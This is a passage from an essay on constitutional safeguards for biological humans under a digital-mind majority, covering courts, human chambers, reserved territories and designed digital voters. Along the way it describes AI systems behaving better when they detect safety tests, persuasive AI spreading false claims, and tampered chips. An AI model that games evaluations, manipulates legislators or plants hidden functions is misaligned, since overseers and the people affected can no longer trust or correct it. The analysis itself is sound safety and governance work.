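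Rosalind Dixon and Vicki Jackson argue in *Hybrid Constitutional Courts* (2019) that foreign judges on a national constitutional court can bring distance from local quarrels and knowledge of other systems, but may lack local knowledge and legitimacy. How well they do depends on why the country wanted them, who appoints and pays them, and how long they serve. Human judges who were paid by a digital legislature and served renewable two-year terms would fail on these grounds even if they held half the seats. It is also hard to say who could serve as an outsider, because every candidate would be either human or digital. A digital judge from another country might have no stake in the local energy supply, but could share a design with the local digital judges.

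A stronger guarantee would be to send all cases about human rights to panels made up only of humans. Human judges would understand hunger, but digital citizens could object that humans were judging their own case, and digital officials might ignore the rulings. A more realistic option would be to let a human panel suspend a law or price for a fixed time, such as sixty days, while a mixed court heard the case. This would keep people fed in the meantime and give the majority less reason to abolish the panel.

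Human panels would also need help preparing their rulings. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a model of judging in which AI helps write the opinion while a human judge keeps control of the decision. If human judges relied on digital clerks to find precedents, summarize evidence and draft rulings, their control could become a formality.

The constitution could require human consent to judicial appointments instead of reserving seats for humans. This would give humans a say over the whole bench, including its digital members. The usual danger is deadlock, because either side can leave seats empty. Alternating strikes would avoid this. An independent body would list candidates, and human and digital representatives would take turns crossing out names until only enough remained to fill the vacant seats. Striking names could not remove a bias that every candidate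 shared, so the makeup of the list would matter a great deal.

Consent would also have to cover changes to a judge after appointment, because a government could otherwise retrain a digital judge instead of replacing it. Human representatives might approve a particular version, and any later version would need new approval. Keeping a judge unchanged would also preserve its mistakes, so fixed terms would still be sensible.

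### When humans cannot follow the argument

Human lawyers may already be at a disadvantage. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, though these were short answers for students rather than courtroom arguments.

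Better advocates can win weaker cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested AI judges on 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of varying skill wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 model configurations acted as judges. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so a judge who ignored advocacy would have ruled for each half the time. The stronger advocate usually won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. For the six large proprietary configurations, the range was narrower, at about 60% to 63%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, one judge favored the stronger more than 90% of the time.

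A human who argued their own case against a digital government could be at a greater disadvantage than the weakest of these models. A right to a lawyer would have to mean a right to digital counsel about as capable as the state's, and the constitution should specify this. Humans would then depend on digital minds both to argue and to decide their cases, and might not notice if their lawyers held back.

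Published reasons are the traditional check on judges, but a digital court could hide a weak ruling in a million pages. To prevent this, a constitution could require each judgment to be short enough for a human to read in a day, and give legal force only to the reasoning in it. Judges might dislike having to simplify, but a ruling that takes away people's food should rest on an argument they can understand.

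Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons an AI system gives, however readable, may not be what produced its decision. Human judges have the same fault, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that published opinions often leave out part of the real reasoning on purpose. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI judge's ruling would be unacceptable even if it matched a good human judge's, because it would come from patterns in legal texts instead of legal reasons. This seems a fair criticism of a system that only predicts judgments, but it may not apply to every digital mind.

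People can at least check whether a ruling's sources are real and support it. In the Colombian study, only about half of the legal rules models cited in their written answers were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. The models worked from memory, so a court with a law library should do much better. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the structure of the reasoning instead of counting votes when the voting models make the same errors. A human reviewer with digital help could check a ruling's reasoning one step at a time, provided the helper was not another copy of the judge.

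Copying would also make digital judges easier to test than human ones. Human representatives could give one copy of a proposed judge a thousand disputes, then give another copy the same disputes with the human and digital parties exchanged. If the human side won 500 times in the first set and the digital side, now with the same arguments, won 700 times in the second, that would suggest the judge favored digital parties. Cases about food would need more care, because a human and a digital mind differ in ways that ought to affect the result. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes recognize when people are testing their safety, so a judge might behave better in tests than in real cases. To make that harder, reviewers could mix real cases with invented ones and keep testing throughout the judge's term.

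## A legislative chamber elected only by humans

Courts mostly deal with laws after a legislature has passed them. A *human chamber*, a legislative house that only biological humans elect, could stop a harmful law before it passes. It would extend the idea of the human consent rule from constitutional amendments to budgets and ordinary laws, such as those that took the vote from Ceylon's estate workers.

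### Four forms of human representation

| Form | Rule | What humans could stop | What they could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | Humans elect some members of a shared house, who vote like any others | A bill that nearly half of the other members also oppose | Anything most digital members firmly want |
| Delaying chamber | Humans can hold up any bill for a fixed time | Hasty laws, and laws whose support fades | A law the majority still wants when the time runs out |
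| Limited veto | Bills that touch humans need the human chamber's consent | New laws on the protected subjects | Laws classed as being about something else |
| General veto | Every bill needs the human chamber's consent | Any new law, including the budget | Court rulings, officials' decisions and inaction |

Reserved seats are the weakest form. In a shared house of 100, five human members could defeat a bill only if at least 45 of the other 95 voted against it too.

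Even a general veto can only keep existing law in force, but it cannot compel officials to carry that law out. If the law promises each human 120 units of energy a month, a human chamber can block its repeal but cannot make the energy authority deliver. The chamber also cannot use its veto to raise a pension that rising prices have made too small.

A chamber has more leverage over laws that lapse unless they are renewed. If taxes expired every year and renewing them required the human chamber's consent, it could refuse until the state paid humans' pensions. Cyprus gave its minority something close to this power.

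### Why give a minority a veto

John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former vice president, made the best-known American argument for such vetoes. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, he argued that a simple majority lets the strongest interests exploit the rest. He proposed a *concurrent majority*, in which government acts only with the consent of each major interest. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* quotes his demand that each interest have "either a concurrent voice in making and executing the laws, or a veto". Calhoun expected this to encourage compromise. Rice's *John C. Calhoun* (1991) quotes a passage in which he even expected it to spread "kind feelings" between factions.

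Calhoun wanted to protect slavery from a national majority that might restrict it. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* notes that he went further than earlier Southern politicians, who had called slavery a necessary evil. Enslaved people were more than half of South Carolina's population, but his theory gave them no veto. A minority veto, like a supermajority rule, can protect an unjust status quo, though this doesn't refute the case for such vetoes. If humans set up their chamber while they still owned digital minds, they could use its veto to keep owning them.

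The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed a theory of democratic power-sharing in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), drawing on countries such as the Netherlands and Belgium. He recommended that deeply divided societies have a governing coalition of all the main groups, a veto for each group on its vital interests, seats and public jobs in proportion to each group's population, and self-government for each group in its own affairs. Proportionality would do little for humans if they were 1% of the population. Lijphart also thought power-sharing worked best where no group had a majority, because every group then needs partners. A digital supermajority is close to the worst case for his theory, unless digital minds are divided into groups that need allies.

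Critics object that mutual vetoes cause deadlock, and worry that power-sharing freezes group identities, since politicians who need votes only from their own group have little reason to appeal to anyone else. A human chamber could lead everyone to see politics as a contest between humans and digital minds, even though humans would do better if digital minds were arguing with each other.

### Cyprus, 1960 to 1964

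When Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960, about four fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots and 18% were Turkish Cypriots. Greek Cypriots had fought for union with Greece, and Turkish Cypriot leaders had answered with a demand for partition. Greece, Turkey and Britain negotiated a settlement that ruled out both. As described by Plaza (1965), in *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General*, it protected the Turkish Cypriots in several ways:

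- They elected the vice-president and held three of the ten ministries, 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives, 30% of civil service posts and 40% of the army.
- Tax laws, municipal laws and changes to the electoral law needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish members.
- The vice-president, like the Greek Cypriot president, could veto laws and cabinet decisions on foreign affairs, defense and security. On other subjects, either could only ask for reconsideration.
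- Nobody could amend the "Basic Articles" that contained the settlement. Other articles needed two thirds of each group's members.
- Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the arrangement by treaty, and Greece and Turkey stationed 950 and 650 soldiers on the island.

Every citizen of Cyprus had to belong to either the Greek or the Turkish community. The constitution, published in ICL's *Cyprus > Constitution* (1960), gave people who were neither three months to choose and assigned a married woman to her husband's community. Armenians and Maronites joined the Greek community.

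The constitution also required separate Greek and Turkish municipalities in the five main towns, but the president and vice-president could not agree on the boundaries. Turkish Cypriots could not force the government to create the municipalities, but their deputies could block taxes. In December 1961 they blocked the income tax bill, and Cyprus had no unified income tax law until 1966. *Overview of the Constitution*, which leans towards the Greek Cypriot side, accuses them of holding up taxes to win unrelated concessions. Turkish Cypriots told Plaza's mission that the Greek side had never sincerely tried to honor their rights. Both complaints could be true, because a group that cannot enforce one promise has a strong reason to use its veto on other issues.

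The vice-president also vetoed a plan for an army of mixed units, because he wanted separate ones. The Supreme Constitutional Court, with one Greek judge, one Turkish judge and a neutral president, could interpret the constitution but could not settle political disputes. It stopped sitting in July 1963 after its president resigned.

In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen changes, including abolishing the vetoes and the separate majorities and reducing the Turkish share of posts to match their share of the population. Turkish Cypriot leaders refused, and fighting broke out on December 21. Barricades in Nicosia then kept the vice-president and the Turkish ministers and deputies from their offices, though Plaza thought they might have stayed away anyway for political reasons. Without them, the Greek Cypriot members introduced conscription, created a national guard, passed taxes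 and unified the municipalities. In late 1964 a reorganized Supreme Court upheld, on grounds of necessity, the law that had merged the courts.

The Greek Cypriots began treating laws passed without Turkish Cypriot consent as valid, though they never lawfully repealed the Turkish Cypriots' vetoes. A digital legislature could bypass a human chamber in the same way, by declaring an emergency and continuing to pass laws without its consent.

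The outside guarantors did not save the arrangement either. The treaty let each of them act alone to restore it if they couldn't agree on joint action, but they wanted different things. Turkey bombed the island in August 1964 and invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers. Cyprus is still divided. Turkish Cypriots at least had a powerful state nearby that cared about them, and humans might not have an equivalent.

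### New Zealand and Belgium

New Zealand's parliament created four seats for Māori in 1867 as a temporary measure. It now has seven, although it never entrenched them and could abolish them by an ordinary majority. Before winning the 2008 election, the National Party promised to phase them out. It then dropped the plan in a deal with the Māori Party, whose support it wanted.

The seats probably lasted partly because they took so little power from the majority. Māori had four seats, far fewer than their share of the population would have given them, and no veto. Meanwhile, the Māori share of land in the North Island fell from about 80% in 1860 to about 27% in 1910. Reserved seats for humans might similarly survive for a century while humans lost nearly everything else.

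Belgium is better evidence that a veto can last. Since 1970, laws on sensitive subjects, such as the powers of the regions, have needed a majority of the Dutch-speaking members and a majority of the French-speaking members in each house, as well as two thirds of the votes overall. The drawback has been slow government. After the 2010 election, the parties took 541 days to form a coalition.

French speakers are about 40% of Belgium's population, and they and the Dutch speakers need each other to govern. Belgium has also given its regions and language communities many of the powers that would otherwise cause disputes. Humans could copy that division of powers, but they would not have a comparable share of the population.

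### Who decides which bills touch humans

A digital majority would be more likely to accept a limited veto than a general one. The limited veto's weakness is that somebody has to decide which bills it covers. A veto over only the bills that mention humans would miss bills that affect them without mentioning them, such as one that sets a uniform energy price or lets factories remove oxygen from the air. Extending the veto to every bill that affects humans would practically make it a general veto.

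A digital majority that controls which bills are subject to the human chamber's veto can avoid the veto without abolishing it. In Britain, the Speaker of the House of Commons decides which bills count as "money bills", which the House of Lords can delay for only a month, and no court may question the decision. Between 2015 and 2021 the Speaker also decided which bills affected only England, so that English members could block them, but the Commons then abolished that procedure by an ordinary vote. A digital Speaker could do humans a great deal of harm by misclassifying bills accidentally, and more by doing so deliberately.

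In Belgium, the language minority can itself suspend a bill if three quarters of its members of parliament declare that the bill would seriously harm relations between the communities. The cabinet, which has equal numbers from the two language groups apart from the prime minister, then looks for a solution. Similarly, three quarters of a human chamber could claim that any bill affects humans. To keep this from becoming a general veto, the constitution might allow only twenty claims a year. Each claim would cover a whole policy, so that the majority could not exhaust the limit by splitting a policy into many bills.

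The Cypriot vice-president had fifteen days to veto a law and four to veto a cabinet decision, and either took effect if he did not act in time. A human chamber would face much faster legislators, so its failure to respond should count as refusal.

### How a threat can defeat a blocking house

The House of Lords could once block almost any bill. In 1909 it rejected the Liberal government's budget. After staying in power through two elections, the Liberals introduced a bill to replace the Lords' general veto with a delay of about two years. The Lords had the votes to reject this bill too, but King George V had agreed to create enough new lords to pass it if necessary, and Prime Minister Asquith had a list of about 250 candidates. In August 1911 the Lords passed the bill by 131 votes to 114, before the King had appointed any of them.

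A constitution could rule out this threat by fixing the size of the human chamber and letting only humans elect it. A digital majority could still threaten to manufacture loyal human voters, or to found a new state without the chamber. Human legislators might then give up their veto to keep some power of delay. The Lords still kept an absolute veto over one subject, bills that would let a parliament sit for more than five years. Humans might do well to ask for a similar veto over a short list of subjects that the majority could accept, such as food, energy, air and the human electoral roll.

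### Whether humans could judge the bills

Members of a human chamber also need to understand the bills they vote on. They might have to ask digital minds to explain a bill, and some of those minds would want it to pass.

AI systems are already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Of those initially opposed, 48% supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

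Suppose a human chamber of 201 members opposes a bill by 150 votes to 51. The bill would pass if a third of its opponents changed their minds. Legislators with parties and staff would probably be harder to persuade than paid volunteers. But the digital minds would be far more capable than these models, and could spend years of their own time studying each member.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do, including how they vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one of two experiments, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI can change legislators' votes.

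AI's persuasive advantage over human experts seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers held it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

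### Advisers, debates and waiting periods

A human chamber could require lobbyists to send short messages at a human pace. This worked in the experiment, although a much more capable mind might need fewer words. Warning people that an AI might be trying to persuade them also reduced its effect, by about 48% in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. But about half the effect remained, and legislators would presumably know about the risk already.

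Giving the chamber opposing advisers may be more useful. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with one AI that argued for a single answer did not improve it. Weighted voting among several people did best, at 65.3%, but was still wrong about a third of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate and three other methods of oversight all succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

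Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people could deal with highly persuasive AIs by using "guardian AIs" to help them evaluate arguments. They admit that it would be hard to verify that a guardian was honest. One of their answers is a chain of trust, in which people rely on different experts who have each checked a different AI, and accept a conclusion when the AIs agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the AIs made the same errors, as the models tested for use as judges often did.

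An older, weaker AI might be easier to trust, but it could also be misled. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of one such model, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. AI advisers can also change their answers when someone rewords the question, a problem that *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) notes in AI simulations of politics. Human legislators should therefore ask the same question in several ways.

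Waiting periods could help because persuasion fades. In the study that tested AI against debaters and canvassers, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Requiring a second vote several months later would therefore remove much of the effect of a single conversation, but not of a campaign that continued until that vote.

Like the delay for new digital voters, these periods would have to run in human time, and much faster digital legislators would be tempted to bypass a chamber that made them wait for every decision. One compromise would let urgent laws take effect at once but expire after sixty days unless the human chamber renewed them. This would not apply to laws that could do irreversible harm in the meantime.

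## Human self-government and reserved territory

A digital legislature could bypass a human chamber by carrying on without it, as the Greek Cypriots did in 1964. It would be harder to bypass a territory where humans ran their own police, courts, farms, power stations and register of residents. A majority that wanted to cut their food supply or strike names off the register would have to send in its own officials and remove the human ones.

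Governing their own territory also lets humans make the everyday decisions that carry out the law, which a veto does not. A registrar from Jackson Giles's own community might have registered him to vote. A border also helps rival digital factions agree that a breach has happened, because soldiers crossing it are easier to recognize than an unfair energy price.

### Four forms of self-government

| Form | Source of the group's powers | How the majority could end it | Example |
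|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated autonomy | A law of the central legislature | Repeal the law, unless the territory must consent | Hong Kong; Åland, which must consent |
| Federal statehood | The federal constitution | Usually, amend the constitution | Germany's states |
| Reserve held in trust | Treaties and laws under which the majority's government holds land for the group | Sell the land or manage it badly | Many Native American reservations |
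| Independence under treaty | The group's own constitution | Break the treaty and invade | Belgium, whose neutrality five powers guaranteed in 1839 |

A territory's autonomy depends more on the rule for changing its status than on whether the country is called a federation. India is a federation, but its parliament can reorganize a state by simple majority. In 2019 it split Jammu and Kashmir into two territories under Delhi's control, when the state had no sitting legislature to object.

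Independence would end the majority's legal power over humans, but humans would then have to rely on allies instead of courts for protection. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain declared war the same day, partly because it did not want Germany to hold the ports across the Channel.

### Åland: consent and a quiet century

The people of Åland, a group of islands between Sweden and Finland, wanted to join Sweden when Finland left Russia in 1917. In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland on conditions quoted in *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2025). Finland had to preserve Swedish in the schools, keep land in islanders' hands, put reasonable limits on newcomers' votes and appoint a governor the islanders trusted.

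Åland's current autonomy law, available in English as Finlex's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2021), took effect in 1993. Åland's parliament legislates on areas including schools, health care, policing and farming. Finland keeps control of foreign policy, the courts, most criminal law and the armed forces. Both parliaments must approve changes to the act, Finland's through the procedure for constitutional amendments and Åland's by two thirds of the votes cast. People without the local right of domicile face limits on acquiring land.

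This is much like a human consent rule, but the islanders also run most of the services that the rule protects. Finland's president can still annul an Åland law that exceeds the islands' powers or affects national security. In 1924, under the first autonomy act, the president rejected 30 of the 62 bills that reached him. Oikeusministeriö's *Ahvenanmaan itsehallintolain uudistaminen* (2026), a Finnish justice ministry working group's proposal for a new autonomy act, would keep the present grounds for a veto.

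The League promised to watch over the settlement, and Åland's parliament could send it complaints through the Finnish government, but never did. The League dissolved in 1946 and no other body took over its role, so Spiliopoulou Åkermark describes the guarantees as "frozen". Åland has kept its autonomy for eighty years without its original enforcer. In 2017, 87.2% of its people still had Swedish as their first language, according to world-autonomies.info's *Territorial Autonomies*.

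Åland's autonomy has probably lasted because Finland would have gained so little by breaking its promise. The islands have about 30,000 people in a country of 5.6 million. Swedish is also a national language on the mainland, where its speakers have parties and votes, and Finland values good relations with Sweden.

Similar legal texts failed in the Memel territory, which received autonomy under Lithuania in 1924 through an agreement with four powers. Lithuania extended martial law to the territory in 1926 and later set up its own court to interpret the autonomy statute, which let it judge its own disputes with the territory. Germany took the territory in 1939.

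The outside supervision that worked between the wars was local. In Upper Silesia, which Germany and Poland divided in 1922, a local commission under a Swiss president received 2,283 petitions from minorities and settled 1,929 of them amicably. The League's central procedure handled 950 petitions, of which 16 reached the Council's agenda. The Silesian arrangement expired after fifteen years, and a time limit was later a flaw in Zimbabwe's constitution too.

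Åland is also demilitarized. The *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1922), signed by ten states, forbids bases and fortifications, makes the islands neutral in wartime, and allows only police and limited visits by Finnish forces in peacetime. Neighbors have less reason to seize a territory that cannot threaten them. *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones* (Peifer, 2026) argues for keeping this status.

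Security concerns are now putting pressure on Åland's land rules too. In November 2026 Finland's government proposed urgent changes to the autonomy act to let the state buy out property in Åland on security grounds, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026). Nya Åland's *Åland får nytt skydd mot nationella säkerhetshot* reports that the bill, which also covers businesses, is before Finland's parliament. Åland's parliament must also agree, because the bill would amend the act. A digital majority that wanted to enter a human territory would probably also cite security, and it might not need the territory's consent.

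### Native American treaties: land that the owners could sell

The Treaty of Medicine Lodge (1867) reserved land in what is now Oklahoma for the Kiowa and Comanche. It barred any transfer of that land unless three quarters of the tribes' adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale. The tribes objected that interpreters had misled them and that too few men had signed, but Congress approved an altered version of the deal in 1900.

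Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had full power over tribal affairs, could override the treaty, and must be presumed to have acted in good faith. The government had already opened more than two million acres to settlers by lottery in 1901. The consent rule gave no protection, despite its high threshold, because the government that had promised to follow it could also cancel it.

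From 1887, Congress divided Native American reservations into family plots and opened the "surplus" to outsiders. Tribal land fell by 65%, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. About 27 million acres of the lost land had belonged to individual Native Americans, who lost it after the government lifted restrictions on selling and taxing their plots. A digital legislature could shrink human territory in the same way, by dividing it into plots that individual humans could freely sell when they needed money. Åland's land rules guard against this, but they also lower the price an islander can get for a house.

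In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation. Oklahoma therefore had no power to try Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, for a crime there. The reservation covers about three million acres, including much of Tulsa, and Oklahoma's courts soon applied the reasoning to other tribes. But the ruling did not change who owned the land, most of which still belongs to people outside the tribes. The Court also repeated that Congress may break a treaty if it says so clearly. In 2022, after one justice had been replaced, a new majority of five let Oklahoma prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations.

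### Hong Kong: fifty years, cut short

Britain and China agreed in 1984 that Hong Kong would keep its economic system, courts and way of life for fifty years after its return to China in 1997. The Basic Law put this promise into effect but gave the standing committee of China's legislature the final power to interpret the law.

The committee first used that power in 1999, to reverse a ruling by Hong Kong's highest court at the request of the city's own government. The court had ruled that many mainland-born children of residents could settle in Hong Kong, and the government estimated that 1.67 million people might come. A human government worried about newcomers could easily make the same mistake and invite the majority to reinterpret its guarantee.

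The Basic Law left Hong Kong to write its own national security laws. The city's government shelved a bill in 2003 after about half a million people marched against it. After the 2019 protests, Beijing wrote the law itself. The standing committee passed it on June 30, 2020, and it took effect at 11 p.m. that day, when the public first saw the full text. It overrides conflicting local laws, lets mainland courts try some cases, and created a security office whose staff are outside Hong Kong's jurisdiction when on duty. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the city's legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90.

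All of this was visible to the outside world. Britain called it a breach of the 1984 agreement and offered many Hong Kongers a route to citizenship, but it could not make China back down. Hong Kong had also lost bargaining power. Its economy was about 18% the size of China's in 1997 and under 3% by 2020. It gets most of its fresh water from the mainland, and Chinese troops had been in the city since the handover. Humans would face the same decline in importance, probably much faster.

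### Making a territory more than a line on a map

A territory for ten million people would need roughly 60,000 square kilometers of farmland, about the size of West Virginia, to feed them at today's standard. This assumes the current world average of about 0.6 hectares per person, most of it pasture. A diet with little meat might need a third as much land. Feeding all 8.3 billion humans at today's standard would require a territory covering more than a third of the world's land.

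At the present world average, ten million people use about four gigawatts of electricity, the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. Maintaining that supply is harder than building it, because reactors, solar panels and pumps need spare parts. The territory would also need fertilizer and medicines. Stockpiling several years' worth of these goods would give humans time to find allies during an embargo, but it would not make them independent.

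Computer chips are the hardest item to produce independently, since a population this small could not maintain an advanced chip industry. Humans would have to buy hardware from the majority and check it for hidden functions. If 1% of a shipment had been tampered with, dismantling 300 randomly chosen chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At one in ten thousand, the chance would be only 3%. Inspectors would also have to recognize the tampering. It might be safer to run farms and waterworks on old, simple chips whose designs people can understand.

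Hidden functions in a human territory's infrastructure would let a digital majority interfere there from outside. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a cyberattack on robotic infrastructure could give the attacker control of it intact, which makes attacking more attractive. They are also unsure whether such attacks will become easier or harder to trace. If the territory's pumps stopped, humans might not be able to show who had stopped them. Manual controls would be a useful precaution.

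To control entry by digital minds, a reserved human territory would have to control its data links as well as its roads. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that storing a human brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take more than nine days, but copying a one-terabyte AI model would take just over two hours. Slow links and a ban on powerful computers would keep most digital minds from living in the territory. Its hospitals would then have to consult digital doctors remotely or accept worse medicine.

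An army raised by ten million humans could not defeat the majority's. Its realistic purpose would be to make it impossible to seize the human territory quietly, so that other digital factions had to decide whether to respond. Those factions would have more reason to respond if some of them governed territories under the same constitutional clause, so humans would be safer if their territory were one of a dozen self-governing regions rather than the only one.

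Even a well-stocked human territory would depend on the digital majority for its air, its climate and any river that began outside it, and the majority could ruin these without invading. If self-sufficient humans stopped buying from digital companies, those companies would also have one less reason to defend them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons would still use the same resources as humans, but doubt that this would be enough to make the two groups depend on each other.

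### Leaving Earth to humans

A larger version of the idea would reserve the whole planet for humans. In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined an Earth kept for people who stayed biological, while anyone who wanted superhuman abilities had to leave for space. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a less complete separation, with some zones for machines, some for humans and some for both.

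Reserving Earth for humans is attractive because Earth is a tiny part of what digital minds could use. It intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in space, even within the Solar System. Digital minds that had moved there could leave Earth alone and give up almost nothing.

But they would also become far more powerful than anyone who stayed behind. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and Earth receives nearly 9,000 times that in sunlight. An economy in space that started at humanity's level and doubled its energy use every year would be using more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 13 years, and a thousand times as much ten years after that.

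Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to space could quickly grow far larger than those without it and leave them powerless in a conflict. They think a race to grow is more likely than an immediate attack, because coercion becomes easy once one side is dominant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the first to expand could reach this position without fighting or impoverishing anyone. Latecomers would have to escape Earth's gravity while the leader was already above them. Humans on Earth might not see a breach of the treaty until they could no longer respond to one.

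Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2024 that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do so. Someone with $170 billion does not give a stranger $77, although $77 is about the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share is of the Sun's light. This seems right about minds that care nothing for humans. But if even a few powerful digital factions cared slightly about humans and could restrain the rest, it would help that leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up so little.

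The treaty would also have to protect Earth's sunlight. Solar collectors in space could shade the planet without anyone landing on it, and losing about 2% of its sunlight would cool it roughly as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm it.

When digital minds first reached two thirds of the vote, most of them would probably still be running on Earth, so reserving the planet for humans would mean moving out most of its citizens. Capping new hardware on Earth and sending later growth into space would be easier to accept. Humans would do best to negotiate this before anyone had a large industry in space, while digital minds still needed human launch sites and permission.

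Biological humans might also ask for more than Earth. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one possible minimum, that everyone receive a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. That would be about a million stars each, based on the star counts in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper also says that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, a distant human system could be safer than a reserve beside a much stronger neighbor, though few people alive today would reach it.

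### Confinement, abuse and the price of land

A government can use a reserve to exclude people from the rest of the country. Under apartheid, South Africa assigned black citizens to ten "homelands" on about 13% of the country's land. Between 1976 and 1981 it declared four of them independent and stripped millions of people of their South African citizenship, including many who had never lived in a homeland. No other country recognized the new states. A digital majority could similarly use a human territory as a reason to dismiss the complaints of humans living elsewhere.

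The constitution would need to ensure that the territory does not reduce humans' rights elsewhere. A territory for ten million people would leave nearly all humans outside it, where they would still need food, courts and a share of power. The digital majority might feel that granting the territory had been generous enough.

Humans could mistreat each other inside the territory. Julia Martinez could not get a federal court to hear her discrimination claim against her tribe, but federal law did provide one remedy, which let people in tribal custody petition for habeas corpus. A human territory could accept a similarly narrow outside power to free prisoners, along with every resident's right to leave.

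Bostrom and Shulman argue that someone could secretly create, imprison or torture digital minds inside a private computer, and that society may need something like child protection services for them. The digital majority would therefore have a good reason to inspect a human territory, but it could also use this risk as an excuse to interfere there. A ban on powerful computers in the territory would also help with this problem, because inspectors would have little to search.

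Finally, the land would be worth something to others, and its value could change. An 1868 treaty promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877 with signatures from only about a tenth of adult Sioux men, although the treaty required three quarters. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the land.

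Digital minds might value reserved land for its sunlight, as people have valued land for its gold. Solar panels covering all 60,000 square kilometers of the example territory could generate about two thirds as much electricity as the world uses today. By leaving that land to humans, digital minds would give up a great deal while they still lived on Earth, but almost nothing once they could collect sunlight in space.

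## Digital minds designed to uphold human rights

Shulman and Bostrom suggest choosing the digital majority's motives in advance, whereas a veto, a court or a reserve has to work with whatever motives that majority has. This would mean creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve an arrangement that protects humans. These minds would uphold the laws and institutions behind that arrangement and design their successors to do the same.

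No past constitutional guarantee has relied on designing voters to uphold it. The drafters of South Africa's and Ceylon's constitutions had to restrain voters who already had their own interests and loyalties. Parents and schools pass on values, but unreliably. An engineer who managed to give one digital mind the aim that humans keep their rights could copy it exactly, and every copy would want the same outcome because the aim doesn't refer to any particular mind. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a population of such copies would also provide plenty of data for predicting their behavior.

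The designed minds and humans together would need only just over a third of the votes to block an amendment under a two-thirds rule. If they held a supermajority, they would also control ordinary laws, budgets and appointments, which would protect humans from much more than amendments.

Digital minds designed to uphold human rights could become a smaller share of the digital population, because minds that spend resources on humans might multiply more slowly than minds that don't. If the designed minds started as 90% of that population and doubled every twelve months, while the rest doubled every ten months, their share would fall to a third after about 21 years. Society would therefore have to regulate the creation of other digital minds too. It would also have to decide who may design voters, since the same technique could produce a supermajority that wanted humans' land.

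### Treaty bots

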